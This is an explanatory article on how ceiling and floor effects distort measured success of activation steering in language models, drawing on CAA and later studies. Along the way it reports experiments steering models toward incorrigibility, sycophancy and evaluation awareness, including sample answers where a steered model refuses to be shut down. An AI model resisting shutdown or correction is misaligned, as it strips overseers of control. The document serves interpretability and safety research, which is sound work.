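# Ceiling and floor effects in measuring the success of activation steering

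## What ceiling and floor effects are in a steering experiment

Activation steering changes the behaviour of a language model while it runs, without retraining it. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Each layer passes the next a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to those activations. A well-chosen vector makes the model, for example, refuse more requests or flatter its users less.

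Researchers usually report the success of steering as a change in a rate or a score, and most of these measures have a minimum and a maximum. A model that already refuses 98% of harmful requests can gain only 2 percentage points, however good the vector. A ceiling effect occurs when scores bunch at the top of a scale and hide real differences, and a floor effect occurs when the same happens at the bottom. An exam on which half the class gets full marks has a ceiling effect, because the marks no longer separate the best students from the good ones. In a steering experiment, these effects can make a strong vector look weak, or make steering in one direction look far more effective than steering in the other.

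### Building the vector and adding it

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, set out a popular recipe, contrastive activation addition (CAA). They started from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows the behaviour of interest. One question tells the model that its makers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents. Answer A consents and so counts as corrigible, meaning willing to accept modification; answer B declines. From each question the researchers made two prompts, identical except for the answer letter at the end. They ran both through the model, recorded the activations at the letter in one chosen layer, and subtracted one set from the other. The steering vector is the average of these differences:

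v = (1/|D|) × Σ [a_L(p, c₊) − a_L(p, c₋)]

Here D is the set of questions, p a question, c₊ and c₋ the letters for and against the behaviour, and a_L the activations at layer L. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, so most of what the activations encode about its topic cancels. Without randomisation, the difference between the answer letters would remain, so in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised which letter stood for the behaviour to avoid extracting just a vector for "A" as against "B".

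To steer, the experimenter replaces the activations h at that layer with h + a·v. The size of a, the steering coefficient, determines how strongly the vector pushes the behaviour, and its sign determines whether the push is up or down. Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by trying all of them with coefficients of −1 and +1. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, the effect was largest at layer 13 and its neighbours.

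A coefficient of 2 in one study may be a much larger or smaller intervention than a coefficient of 2 in another, because studies add the vector at different token positions and the vectors differ in length. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token after the user's prompt, while Tan and colleagues added it at the last token only. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, added it at all positions of the prompt.

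### What experimenters measure

The most direct measure is the share of sampled answers that show the behaviour. Models generate text partly by chance, so the experimenter samples several answers to each prompt. A second language model, the judge, often labels the answers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every dose and had a judge mark each answer yes or no.

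With multiple-choice questions, the experimenter can measure a behaviour without sampling answers. They take the probability that the model gives to the answer matching the behaviour and average it over the questions. Panickssery and colleagues did this with 50 held-out questions per behaviour.

A model computes those probabilities from logits, the raw scores it gives each possible next token. The logit difference is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the answer that does not. If p is the probability of the first answer when only these two answers are considered, the logit difference equals ln(p/(1−p)), the log-odds of p. The two measures rank results in the same order, but the logit difference has no upper or lower limit. Tan and colleagues preferred it because they expected it to respond more linearly to a change in the activations. *Understanding Unreliability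 of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also defines the size of a steering effect as the change in logit difference on each question.

A judge can grade free text when the behavior being measured is a matter of degree. Panickssery and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate open-ended answers from 1 to 10. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 4 and takes the judge's expected score, which is the average of the grades weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. The expected score picks up finer differences than a whole-number grade, but it still cannot fall below 1 or rise above 4.

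In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found in simulations that statistical tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. A judge's errors can also create a floor when the behaviour is rare. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a true rate of 0.1% is measured as about 1.1%, and a vector that removed the behaviour would only lower the measured rate to 1%.

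### Baseline and headroom

The baseline rate is how often the unsteered model shows the behaviour on the test prompts. Headroom is how far the rate can move from the baseline in the direction of steering. At a baseline of 95%, headroom is 5 percentage points for steering upwards and 95 for steering downwards.

The baseline depends on the prompts as well as the model. In Panickssery and colleagues' tests on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the refusing answer was 0.78 with no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). A system prompt written to encourage refusal raised it to 0.95, which reduced the upward headroom from 22 points to 5 before any steering. Steering with a coefficient of +1 then raised the average to 0.86 without the system prompt, but lowered it slightly, from 0.95 to 0.92, with the system prompt.

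Baselines near zero are common for undesirable traits. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), a study of what fine-tuning does to models, estimates base rates from four sampled answers per prompt. Under the main judge, the small model Qwen3-1.7B averaged below 0.06 on all but one behaviour and exactly zero on two. In the paper, "elicitation floor" means the upper end of the 95% confidence interval around the base rate, not a floor effect. A fine-tuned model must exceed this value before the behaviour counts as elicited. The study's two judges gave different elicitation floors, so the paper compares each score only with the floor from the same judge.

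### A simple model of the response

A simple way to see what the ends of a scale do is to assume that steering moves the log-odds in a straight line:

p(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + k·a)))

Here p(a) is the probability of the behaviour at coefficient a, b is the log-odds at baseline, and k is the change in log-odds per unit of a. The graph of p(a) against a is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steepest where the probability is 50%.

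Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) derive this form in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* by assuming that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations, and that the log-odds of behaving in line with the concept grow in proportion to the distance along that direction. Moving the activations by a fixed amount then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the prompt. After adding a term for the number of examples in the prompt, they predicted held-out results on Llama-3.1-8B with an average correlation of 0.98 across five sets of questions about personality and outlook.

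Real vectors depart from this model. Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to averages, and only over a limited range of doses. Beyond that range, the probability of the behaviour drifted back towards 0.5, which is chance on a yes-or-no question. Some results contradict the model even at small doses. No value of k makes the probability fall at both positive and negative coefficients, yet in Panickssery and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter language model, the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56 at a coefficient of −1 and to 0.60 at +1.

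Still, the model is good enough to show how much of a difference the starting point makes. Take a dose that shifts the log-odds by 2, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 7.4:

| Baseline | After +2 | Change (points) | After −2 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.1% | +38.1 | 11.9% | −38.1 |
| 95% | 99.3% | +4.3 | 72.0% | −23.0 |
| 2% | 13.1% | +11.1 | 0.28% | −1.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.73% | +0.63 | 0.014% | −0.09 |

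Every push in the table has the same strength, but at a baseline of 95% the downward push looks more than five times as large as the upward one. A reader who saw only the percentages might conclude that the vector is better at suppressing the trait than at producing it. At 2%, the upward push looks larger. The upward push also looks 60 times as strong at a baseline of 50% as at 0.1%. For small doses, the effect depends on the baseline because the slope of the curve is k·p·(1−p), which is 0.25k at 50%, about 0.05k at 95%, 0.02k at 2% and 0.001k at 0.1%. Dividing each change by its headroom, which gives the headroom-normalised gain, still does not make the rows equal.

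Some lopsided results have causes other than a ceiling or floor, and converting probabilities to log-odds gives a rough way to check. In the same Llama 2 experiments without a system prompt, refusal rose by 8 points from its baseline of 0.78 at a coefficient of +1 and fell by 22 points at −1. The downward effect is nearly three times the upward one in probability but a little under twice in log-odds, where the changes are about +0.55 and −1.02. The nearby ceiling therefore accounts for part of the gap. Willingness to coordinate with other AI systems had a baseline probability of 0.22, which rose to 0.39 at +1 and fell to 0.20 at −1. It could have fallen by 22 points but fell by only 2. In log-odds the changes are +0.82 and −0.12, a ratio of almost seven to one, so the floor explains very little of the difference and the vector did have a stronger effect in the positive direction.

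### The scale, the sample or the model

When a rate barely changes near 0% or 100%, the cause may be the scale, the sample size, or a real limit in the model's response. These causes are easy to confuse because they all produce a flat line on a chart of rates.

When the scale is responsible, the vector still has its full effect on the log-odds, but the percentages compress it. Adding another 2 to the log-odds raises a rate of 99.3% to only 99.9%, even though the odds again rise more than sevenfold. Measuring the logit difference, or choosing prompts with a baseline rate nearer 50%, makes the effect visible again.

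A small sample causes a different problem. If none of n sampled answers shows the behaviour, the true rate could still be any value that makes such a result reasonably likely. If the true rate is p, the chance that no answer shows the behaviour is (1−p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, since ln 0.05 is about −3. This result, called the rule of three, is an approximate 95% upper bound on the true rate when the answers are independent and n is above about 30. The bound is 3% with 100 answers and 0.3% with 1,000. By symmetry, if all n answers show the behaviour, the lower bound is about 1 − 3/n.

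A vector that cuts a behaviour from 2% to 0.28% will most likely leave no cases among 100 answers. The rule then gives an upper bound of 3%, which is above the baseline, so an experimenter cannot conclude from the zero alone that the vector suppressed anything. Upward steering from a very low baseline has the same problem. If a vector raises the true rate about sevenfold, from 0.1% to 0.73%, an experimenter who draws 200 steered answers will still see no cases about 23% of the time, and would then report no effect.

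Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that detecting no events does not establish that a treatment is harmless, and that one should also ask how thorough the detection methods were. In steering, those methods are the judge and the choice of prompts. The rule gives an upper bound, which is a poor estimate of the actual frequency. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, points out that using the rule to assign frequencies can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

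Ordinary error bars don't show this uncertainty. The usual standard error of a rate is the square root of p(1−p)/n, which is zero when the observed rate is 0 or 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the interval then has zero width, which wrongly suggests certainty, and recommends a Wilson or Bayesian interval instead. For no events in 200 answers, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 1.9%. Resampling the data does not help, because every resample of a set of zeros is also all zeros. This is how two of the elicitation floors in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* came out at exactly zero, and the selection procedure there also requires at least three answers with a score above zero. Several answers to one prompt also give less information than the same number of answers to different prompts, so the n in the rule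 of three should be closer to the number of prompts when answers to the same prompt tend to agree.

A small sample can also miss a vector's effect on the model's word probabilities. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that steering may make words related to a concept more probable but still too unlikely to appear in sampled text. The measured rate then stays almost constant. When the behaviour can be identified from a few known tokens, measuring their probabilities directly avoids this problem.

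Sometimes a ceiling occurs because the model's own response has stopped growing. Pharmacologists use "ceiling" in this sense for a painkiller that brings no further relief above a certain dose, whatever scale is used to measure pain. Language models have a comparable limit because they normalise their activations, rescaling them to a standard size before later steps use them. At a very large dose, the added vector is much larger than the original activation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then settle at fixed values that depend on the vector and no longer on the prompt. The logit difference flattens along with the rate, so changing the scale reveals no further effect. The rate can flatten well below 100%. If it levels off while the logit difference keeps rising in a straight line, the scale is the likely cause. If the rate levels off at 40% and the logit difference levels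 off too, the response itself has stopped growing. This comparison only makes sense while the text is still coherent, since Panickssery and colleagues found that larger coefficients degraded the quality of open-ended answers.

### Rates averaged over many prompts

Almost every published rate is an average over prompts with different baselines, and the average of several S-shaped curves does not follow the curve of any single prompt. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, give a medical example in which patients' log-odds of some outcome are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and a treatment multiplies every patient's odds by exactly 10. The odds calculated from the patients' average probability rise by a factor of only about 1.6, because the probabilities of patients near 0% or 100% hardly change. If these were prompts instead of patients, the average rate would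 go from 50% to about 62%, while a single prompt that began at 50% would reach 91%.

An average baseline in the middle of the scale can therefore still leave little headroom. Suppose a model shows a behaviour 0.1% of the time on half the test prompts and 99.9% of the time on the other half, so its average baseline is 50%. Adding 2 to the log-odds on every prompt raises the average only to 50.4%. If the baseline were 50% on every prompt, the same change would raise the average to 88.1%. Both cases have the same average baseline, so distinguishing them requires looking at how baselines are distributed across prompts.

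Averaging can also hide the shape of the response. *Slow or sudden*, a review of animal learning research, describes how group averages produced gradual learning curves even though many animals had gone from novice to expert quickly. A gentle rise in a steering curve may likewise consist of many prompts that each switch abruptly at a different dose. Prompts may also differ in k as well as in baseline. Tan and colleagues found that the same vector moved the model the wrong way on some inputs, and for several behaviours it did so on almost half of the inputs. A value of k fitted to an average rate describes that particular set of prompts, and when baselines vary widely, it will usually understate how strongly the vector acts on a typical prompt.

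## Corrigibility and related traits: choosing which way to steer

Many studies report steering in only one direction. The choice of direction matters for traits such as corrigibility, because a chat model trained to accept human control may already score near the top of the scale before steering.

### The first results on Llama 2 Chat

Panickssery and colleagues steered seven behaviours in both directions: corrigibility, refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user whatever the facts), hallucination (inventing facts or accepting a false premise), myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), survival instinct, and coordination with other AI systems. The table gives the average probability of the answer matching each behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter model at coefficients of −1, 0 and +1. The changes in log-odds are calculated from those averages.

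| Behaviour | −1 | Baseline | +1 | Change in points (−1 / +1) | Change in log-odds (−1 / +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | −15 / +45 | −0.89 / +1.95 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | −7 / +28 | −0.33 / +1.15 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | −44 / +27 | −1.96 / +1.74 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | −15 / −7 | −0.64 / −0.31 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | −32 / +15 | −1.37 / +1.04 |
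| Myopic reward | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | −35 / −2 | −1.50 / −0.10 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | −42 / +9 | −1.90 / +0.75 |

In every row, the vector had a larger effect in the direction where the score had more room to move. The two behaviours that began below 0.5 were easier to raise, and the five that began above it were easier to lower. The 13-billion-parameter model fits this pattern for five of the seven behaviours. The exceptions are corrigibility and hallucination, which began at 0.57 and 0.54 and rose about twice as far as they fell.

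Converting the scores to log-odds removes nearly all of the asymmetry between increases and decreases for corrigibility, and much of it for refusal. It removes little for coordination and survival instinct, which still rise two to three and a half times as far as they fall. Averaging over questions with different baselines may account for part of the remaining asymmetry. For sycophancy and myopic reward, adding the vector lowered the behaviour it should have raised. The 2-point fall for myopic reward means little with only 50 test questions, but a ceiling effect cannot explain the fall in sycophancy from 0.69 to 0.62.

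*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), which concerns hints in prompts rather than vectors, combines such a pair of results into an index. This is the difference between the log-odds changes in the two directions, divided by the sum of their sizes plus 0.01. In its worked example, a model favours the young over the old 60% of the time. A hint towards the young raises this to 80%, and a hint towards the old lowers it only to 55%. The log-odds changes are 0.98 and 0.20, so the index is 0.66 in favour of the young. By the same formula, the index for corrigibility in the table is only 0.06 and for hallucination 0.43, both in favour of lowering, while for AI coordination it is 0.37 in favour of raising.

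The CAA paper suggests that two-option questions put a model close to the boundary between showing the trait and not showing it. The seven baselines fit that idea, as they all lie between 0.30 and 0.81.

The baselines are quite different in free text. When GPT-4 rated the same model's open-ended answers, corrigibility started at 2.82 out of 10, rose to 4.70 with the vector added, and fell to 2.30 with it subtracted. The vector therefore looked better at raising corrigibility than at lowering it, the opposite of the result on two-option questions. Sycophancy started at only 0.58 in free text, and adding the vector did raise it, to 1.26.

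The limits of the two-option scale were clearer after fine-tuning. Panickssery and colleagues trained the model to choose the far-sighted answer to the myopic reward questions and then steered it. The probability of the myopic answer was 0.00 at −1, 0.00 at baseline and 0.01 at +1, so the vector appeared to have no effect. In free text, the scores at the same three settings were 0.20, 0.92 and 6.00. They suggested that steering may generalise to open-ended answers better than fine-tuning does. That may be true, but with the baseline already near zero, the two-option questions could not have shown an effect of ordinary size.

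The fine-tuned hallucination model's two-option score was 1.00 at all three coefficients, even though it had room to fall all the way to 0. If the vector still shifted the log-odds by 1.90, as it had before fine-tuning, a score that rounds to 1.00 after subtraction implies a baseline above 99.9%. A baseline that extreme hides the effect of steering in either direction.

### Reversing the corrigibility questions

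In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) studied how much bad training examples damage a steering vector. They corrupted up to 40% of the contrastive pairs for six behaviours in three models (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B). The vectors mostly withstood corruption of 10–20%.

For corrigibility, Anderson and colleagues swapped the two labels, so that the vector pointed towards incorrigibility. Tan and colleagues had steered towards corrigibility on the same questions and summarised the response by its slope. Anderson and colleagues found strong steering towards incorrigibility and a smaller change towards corrigibility. They attributed the difference to the unsteered models already being highly corrigible, especially the two larger ones. In the main text, they say only that the flipped direction gives "more intuitive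 results".

The choice suits a study of corruption, because corruption can visibly weaken a clean vector's effect only if that effect is large.

Swapping the labels does not create a new intervention. Let s(a) be the average logit of the corrigible answer minus that of the incorrigible one, at coefficient a. Exchanging the labels reverses the vector and the score together, so the new score at coefficient a is −s(−a). The gain from steering is then

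−s(−a) − (−s(0)) = s(0) − s(−a)

which is exactly the loss of corrigibility that comes from subtracting the original vector. The dose-response curve is the same one turned through 180 degrees. What changes is the half of it that the experimenter reports.

A bounded scale alone cannot explain why steering produced a smaller change upward than downward, because the standard measure, the average logit difference, has no upper or lower limit. If the logit difference changed linearly with steering strength a, so that s(a) = s(0) + k·a, steering would change it by the same amount in either direction, regardless of the baseline. For example, a push of 2 would take a model that began at a logit difference of 3, equivalent to a probability of 95%, to either 5 or 1. Something in the model's response must therefore differ between the two directions.

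One possible explanation is a limit in the model itself. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering changes the log-odds between paired answers, one showing a concept and the other its opposite. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the log-odds first rose roughly linearly with the dose, then bent and levelled off. If a highly corrigible model starts near its upper plateau, steering can raise it only a little further. The paper varied the dose but did not compare models with high and low baselines, so its curves make this explanation plausible but do not establish it for corrigibility.

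The choice of steering coefficient may also have contributed. For each model and behaviour, Anderson and colleagues measured performance at evenly spaced coefficients between −2 and 2 and kept the largest one in the range where performance was still rising. If the response to upward steering stops rising early, this rule selects a smaller upward coefficient, so the two directions are compared at different strengths.

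A smooth curve has the same slope just to the left and right of zero, so any difference between adding and subtracting the steering vector must come from how the curve bends at larger doses. Publishing the whole curve would show whether upward steering began as steeply as downward steering and then flattened, or whether the response was already bending at the baseline.

The researchers also measured the share of questions on which the model chose the matching answer, which runs from 0 to 1. The results were noisier but mostly similar. For corrigibility, this agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because they had already chosen to steer in the direction where the score had room to move. The share also doesn't change unless an answer flips. It stays the same whether a question's logit difference rises from 3 to 5 or falls from 3 to 1.

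Reversing the dataset tests whether a vector can lower a trait, but not whether it can raise it. In Llama 2 7B, subtracting the myopic reward vector lowered the trait by 35 points, but adding it had no useful effect. Showing that a vector can make a model less corrigible is therefore weak evidence that it can make the model more corrigible.

An upward test can still be useful when the baseline is high. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards corrigibility on 50 two-option questions. The share of corrigible answers rose from 0.86 to 1.00, the maximum possible. They tried coefficients up to 10 and chose the dose on separate questions. Their model and doses differ from those of Anderson and colleagues, so the two results don't conflict. The 14-point gain is only a lower limit on the vector's strength, since a stronger vector would also have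 scored 1.00. Hundia and colleagues wanted to know whether a geometric measure that takes little compute could find the best layer for steering. For corrigibility, the measure's top-ranked layer and the best layer in the full search both scored 1.00, so the test could not distinguish them.

The choice of labels can change which category an experiment falls into. In one kind of corruption, Anderson and colleagues replaced some training pairs with pairs for another trait. They grouped these experiments by the cosine similarity of the two traits' vectors, which measures how closely they point the same way on a scale from −1 to 1. The similarity between the vectors for AI coordination and incorrigibility was −0.67, but it would have been +0.67 with the original labels. The category matters because a robust average, which gives outlying examples less weight, protected steering reliably when the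 two traits pointed in opposite directions and less consistently when they were aligned.

A high score for a trait can mean the opposite of what the trait's name suggests. In Panickssery and colleagues' rating instructions, a high score for "survival instinct" means the model is comfortable with being shut down. In their sample answers, adding the vector made the model consent to being unplugged, and subtracting it made the model refuse. Hundia and colleagues reversed the rating scale so that a high score means resistance to shutdown, but in their sample two-option question for the same trait, the matching answer still supports unplugging the model. Comparing "upward" results for survival instinct therefore requires checking which answer counts as up.

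### Scoring both directions separately

Reporting both steering directions avoids having to choose one. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports both for the seven CAA behaviours in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The score is again the average probability of the matching answer, here calculated over only the two answer options.

To find a layer, Raj first tried every layer at −1 and +1, then tested nine neighbouring layers at coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. At each layer he recorded the largest rise from adding the vector and the largest fall from subtracting it. He selected the layer where the sum of the two was greatest. Writing B(a) for the average score at coefficient a, the sum is

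[max B(a) for a > 0 − B(0)] + [B(0) − min B(a) for a < 0]

The baseline B(0) cancels when the upward and downward gains are added, and the sum can never exceed 1, whatever the baseline. The sum is therefore a reasonable way to choose a layer for a behaviour near either end of the scale, but it does not guarantee that the vector works in both directions. For example, a layer with gains of 0.30 down and 0.02 up has a higher sum than one with gains of 0.15 in each direction.

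Raj then chose a coefficient for each direction, limiting how much accuracy the model could lose on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (everyday reasoning). He used limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points, and allowed a coefficient only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the limit on all three benchmarks. He then fixed the settings and tested them on new questions. A setting passed if the behaviour still moved in the intended direction, with a confidence interval above zero, and the benchmark results still met the limit.

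Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 combinations. At the 1-point budget, 32 of them ended with a coefficient of zero, meaning that Raj found no usable steering. Of the other 24, 23 still moved the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 also kept within the budget. That is a survival rate of 37.5%, or 16% of all 56 combinations. Raj notes that ordinary sampling error can cause failures at this budget even without a real loss of ability. At 3 points, 40 of 55 survived (72.7%), and at 5 points 43 of 56 did (76.8%).

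These rates are of little use for detecting ceilings, because they pool the two directions and count even a tiny gain as a success if its confidence interval excludes zero. The separate gains for sycophancy are more useful. In his tests on new topics, Raj built one vector from questions about language-processing research and another from political questions. When he tested each vector on the topic it came from, subtracting it had a larger effect than adding it in seven of eight comparisons. The gap was widest for Llama 3.1 on the research questions, where subtraction lowered sycophancy by 0.264 and addition raised it by 0.023.

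A ceiling could account for some of that gap. On Hundia and colleagues' mixed sycophancy questions, Llama 3.1 chose the sycophantic answer 86% of the time. At that baseline, Raj's gains would be log-odds changes of −1.43 and +0.21, making the downward effect about 7 times the upward one, compared with 11 times in raw probability. If every question had the same baseline and the pushes were equal in log-odds, the baseline would have to be about 97.5% for the ceiling to explain the whole gap. Raj chose the coefficients for adding and subtracting separately, so the pushes may not have been equal, and a weaker upward push may explain some of the difference.

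Headroom more clearly fails to explain another pair of results from Hundia and colleagues. On two-option questions, Llama 3.1 had a baseline of 0.86 for both corrigibility and sycophancy. Steering upward at the layer that best separated the training examples raised corrigibility to 1.00 but lowered sycophancy to 0.82. Since the headroom was the same, the difference must come from the vectors or from how the model responds to them. Even the best layer in the full search raised sycophancy only to 0.88, one more question out of 50 than the baseline.

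In free text, Raj used 24 prompts for each of three behaviours in each model. He steered at the settings selected under the 3-point budget, and a judge model rated the answers from 0 to 4 without knowing which had been steered:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Baseline | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

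Sycophancy changed as intended when steered in either direction. It fell by 0.94 of the 2.29 points available below the baseline (41%) and rose by 0.48 of the 1.71 points available above it (28%), so unequal headroom explains only part of the difference between the two changes. Refusal had 1.38 points of room above the baseline, yet adding the vector lowered the score slightly. Hallucination began near the middle of the scale and rose whichever way Raj steered.

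Floor and ceiling effects cannot turn a fall in a score into a rise. One possible cause of such a reversal is damage to the text, which a judge can mistake for invented facts. Hundia and colleagues warn of this error, and they excluded settings at which more than a few answers lost their fluency. Raj saw signs of damage in Llama 3.1. Even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model never finished its answer to 7 of 24 refusal prompts with the vector subtracted, or to 5 of 24 hallucination prompts with it added. He removed those prompts from all three conditions for that model before judging. This kept the comparison fair, but the averages cover only prompts for which the steered model could finish its answer.

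### Traits without an opposite

Whether a trait's score can fall at all depends partly on what the bottom of the scale means. Panickssery and colleagues rated each behaviour from absent to full strength, but for corrigibility, zero meant rigid resistance to correction. The rubric specified no particular score for an answer that took no position.

Hundia and colleagues therefore used two scales. Corrigibility, myopic reward and survival instinct have meaningful opposites, so they rated these from −5 to 5, with 0 for an answer that takes no clear stance. They rated hallucination and sycophancy from 0 to 5, reasoning that an answer cannot be less hallucinatory than an accurate one or less sycophantic than an honest one.

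Downward steering has to be interpreted differently on the two scales. A fall in the corrigibility score from 3 to 0 indicates a loss of willingness, and a further fall to −4 indicates active resistance. The sycophancy score cannot fall below 0. If the unsteered model is already honest on every prompt, a score that stays at 0 after the vector is subtracted counts as neither a failure nor a success, because there was no sycophancy to remove.

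They rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 so that all five behaviours could be reported together. A score of 0.5 means "no clear stance" for corrigibility but "halfway to full sycophancy" for sycophancy. A gain of 0.2 is two points on the original corrigibility rubric and one point on the sycophancy rubric. Comparing headroom across such traits therefore means little, even though their scores share a range.

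The middle of a two-sided scale is also useful only if the judge uses it correctly. In one of their printed examples, the unsteered model answers a question about rewards by saying it can't want any. That answer is neutral, but the judge gave it −5 for myopic reward, the score for a clear preference for the long term. The steered answer, which would take the smaller reward now, got +5. The judge thus recorded a change of 10 points, the largest possible, when the change was 5 by the scale's own definition. The judge's prompt describes the two ends of the scale but doesn't define 0 as neutral, which may explain the error.

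Sycophancy may also have an opposite, which is contradicting users even when they are right. A rubric that measures only excessive agreement would give a model that did this a perfect 0. Raj describes the non-sycophantic answer in the two-option data as maintaining a contrary judgment despite the user's preference, which comes close to treating contradiction as the opposite of sycophancy. An experimenter who subtracts a sycophancy vector therefore needs a second measure, such as accuracy on questions where the user is correct. Panickssery and colleagues ran a broadly similar check on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Subtracting the vector in the 13-billion-parameter model raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.60 to 0.62, and adding it lowered the probability to 0.57.

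### When choosing the sign is sound

It is sound to choose the direction of steering after seeing the baseline, as long as the choice depends only on the baseline. For example, if the unsteered model is corrigible 97% of the time, an experimenter can decide to test only whether a vector lowers that figure. The same rule should apply to every behaviour in the study, and the conclusion about corrigibility should be limited to whether the vector lowers it. The baseline and the effect are best measured on different sets of questions. Otherwise, a baseline that was high by chance will tend to be lower when measured again, and the drop will look like an effect of steering.

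Choosing a direction becomes selective reporting when the experimenter tries both signs, publishes the better one and describes the vector as controlling the trait in general. Chance alone then produces an apparent effect. Suppose a vector does nothing, and the measured gain in each direction has an independent error with standard deviation σ. The larger of the two gains will be about 0.56σ on average. It will be somewhat larger if both gains are measured from the same baseline, because an error in the baseline inflates one gain and shrinks the other. Testing the chosen sign on new questions, as Raj did with his settings, removes this bias but does not justify a claim about the other direction.

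By this standard, Anderson and colleagues went beyond choosing from the baseline, because they had also seen which direction steered better. They disclosed this, and their conclusions are about corruption rather than the strength of steering, so the choice does little harm in their study. But it would mislead a reader who took their results as an estimate of how steerable corrigibility is.

Sometimes an experimenter reverses a steering vector because it points the wrong way. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that on three of four tasks, the CAA vector steered the model away from the intended behaviour at most layers. Reversing such a vector may fix it, but the problem isn't a lack of headroom. If a paper says only that it "flipped the direction", readers can't tell whether the model already scored near the top of the scale or the vector was faulty.

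Researchers can also test each sign of steering on prompts where the measured behaviour has room to change. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) steers a model towards treating a prompt as a test or as real use, and measures how often a particular marker appears. Without steering, the marker appeared on 98.1% of questions from a reasoning benchmark and on 4.4% of prompts from real conversations. The researchers tested steering towards real use on the benchmark questions, where the marker could become rarer, and steering towards a test on the conversations, where it could become more common. For both, they kept only settings that left benchmark accuracy within 5 points of the unsteered model's.

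This gives each direction more than 95 percentage points of room to move, but equal shifts in log-odds would still produce unequal changes in percentage points. A shift of 2 in log-odds would lower 98.1% by about 11 points and raise 4.4% by about 21.

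## Forty behaviours scored by logit difference

Percentages can distort the size of a steering effect, and one remedy is to measure it in logits from the start. Tan and colleagues did this for 40 behaviours in two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Several later studies reuse their measure of success, the steerability slope, to rank behaviours by how easily a vector steers them.

### From two answers to one slope

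Most of the 40 datasets come from a collection of model-written questions about personality, politics, ethics and AI risk. Tan and colleagues used 40% of the questions in each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% for testing. For each test question they computed the logit difference, m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋), where y₊ is the option that shows the behaviour. They averaged m over the test questions at each of seven steering coefficients (−1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5) and fitted a least-squares line to the seven averages, whose slope is the steerability slope. A slope of 2 means that each extra unit of the coefficient adds about 2 to the mean logit difference. A negative slope means that raising the coefficient lowers the mean logit difference overall, the opposite of the intended effect.

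They preferred logits to probabilities for their linearity, and the fit relies on it, since a straight line fits an S-shaped probability curve badly. They also checked that two logits were enough. The option letters A and B consistently had the two highest logits, and when an answer began with either letter, the rest usually agreed with that choice.

They steered at layer 13 for every dataset in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen, so a low slope could have meant only that the layer was wrong for that dataset. When they repeated the layer search on the datasets with the lowest slopes, the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. The datasets also ranked similarly in the two models, with a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.77 (1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated).

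### What the logit scale repairs

The logit scale makes equal pushes look equal from any baseline, and it also solves the problem of averaging over prompts with different baselines. The least-squares slope of an average is the average of the individual slopes, so a dataset's slope is the mean of its questions' slopes. In the earlier example with half the prompts at 0.1% and half at 99.9%, a push of 2 barely moves the average rate but raises the mean logit difference by 2.

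Readers cannot tell from a change in logits alone how many answers changed. A model that shows a behaviour 99.9% of the time has a logit difference of about 6.9. Adding 2 raises the rate to about 99.99% and lowers the expected number of exceptions per 1,000 answers from 1 to 0.14, which users would not notice.

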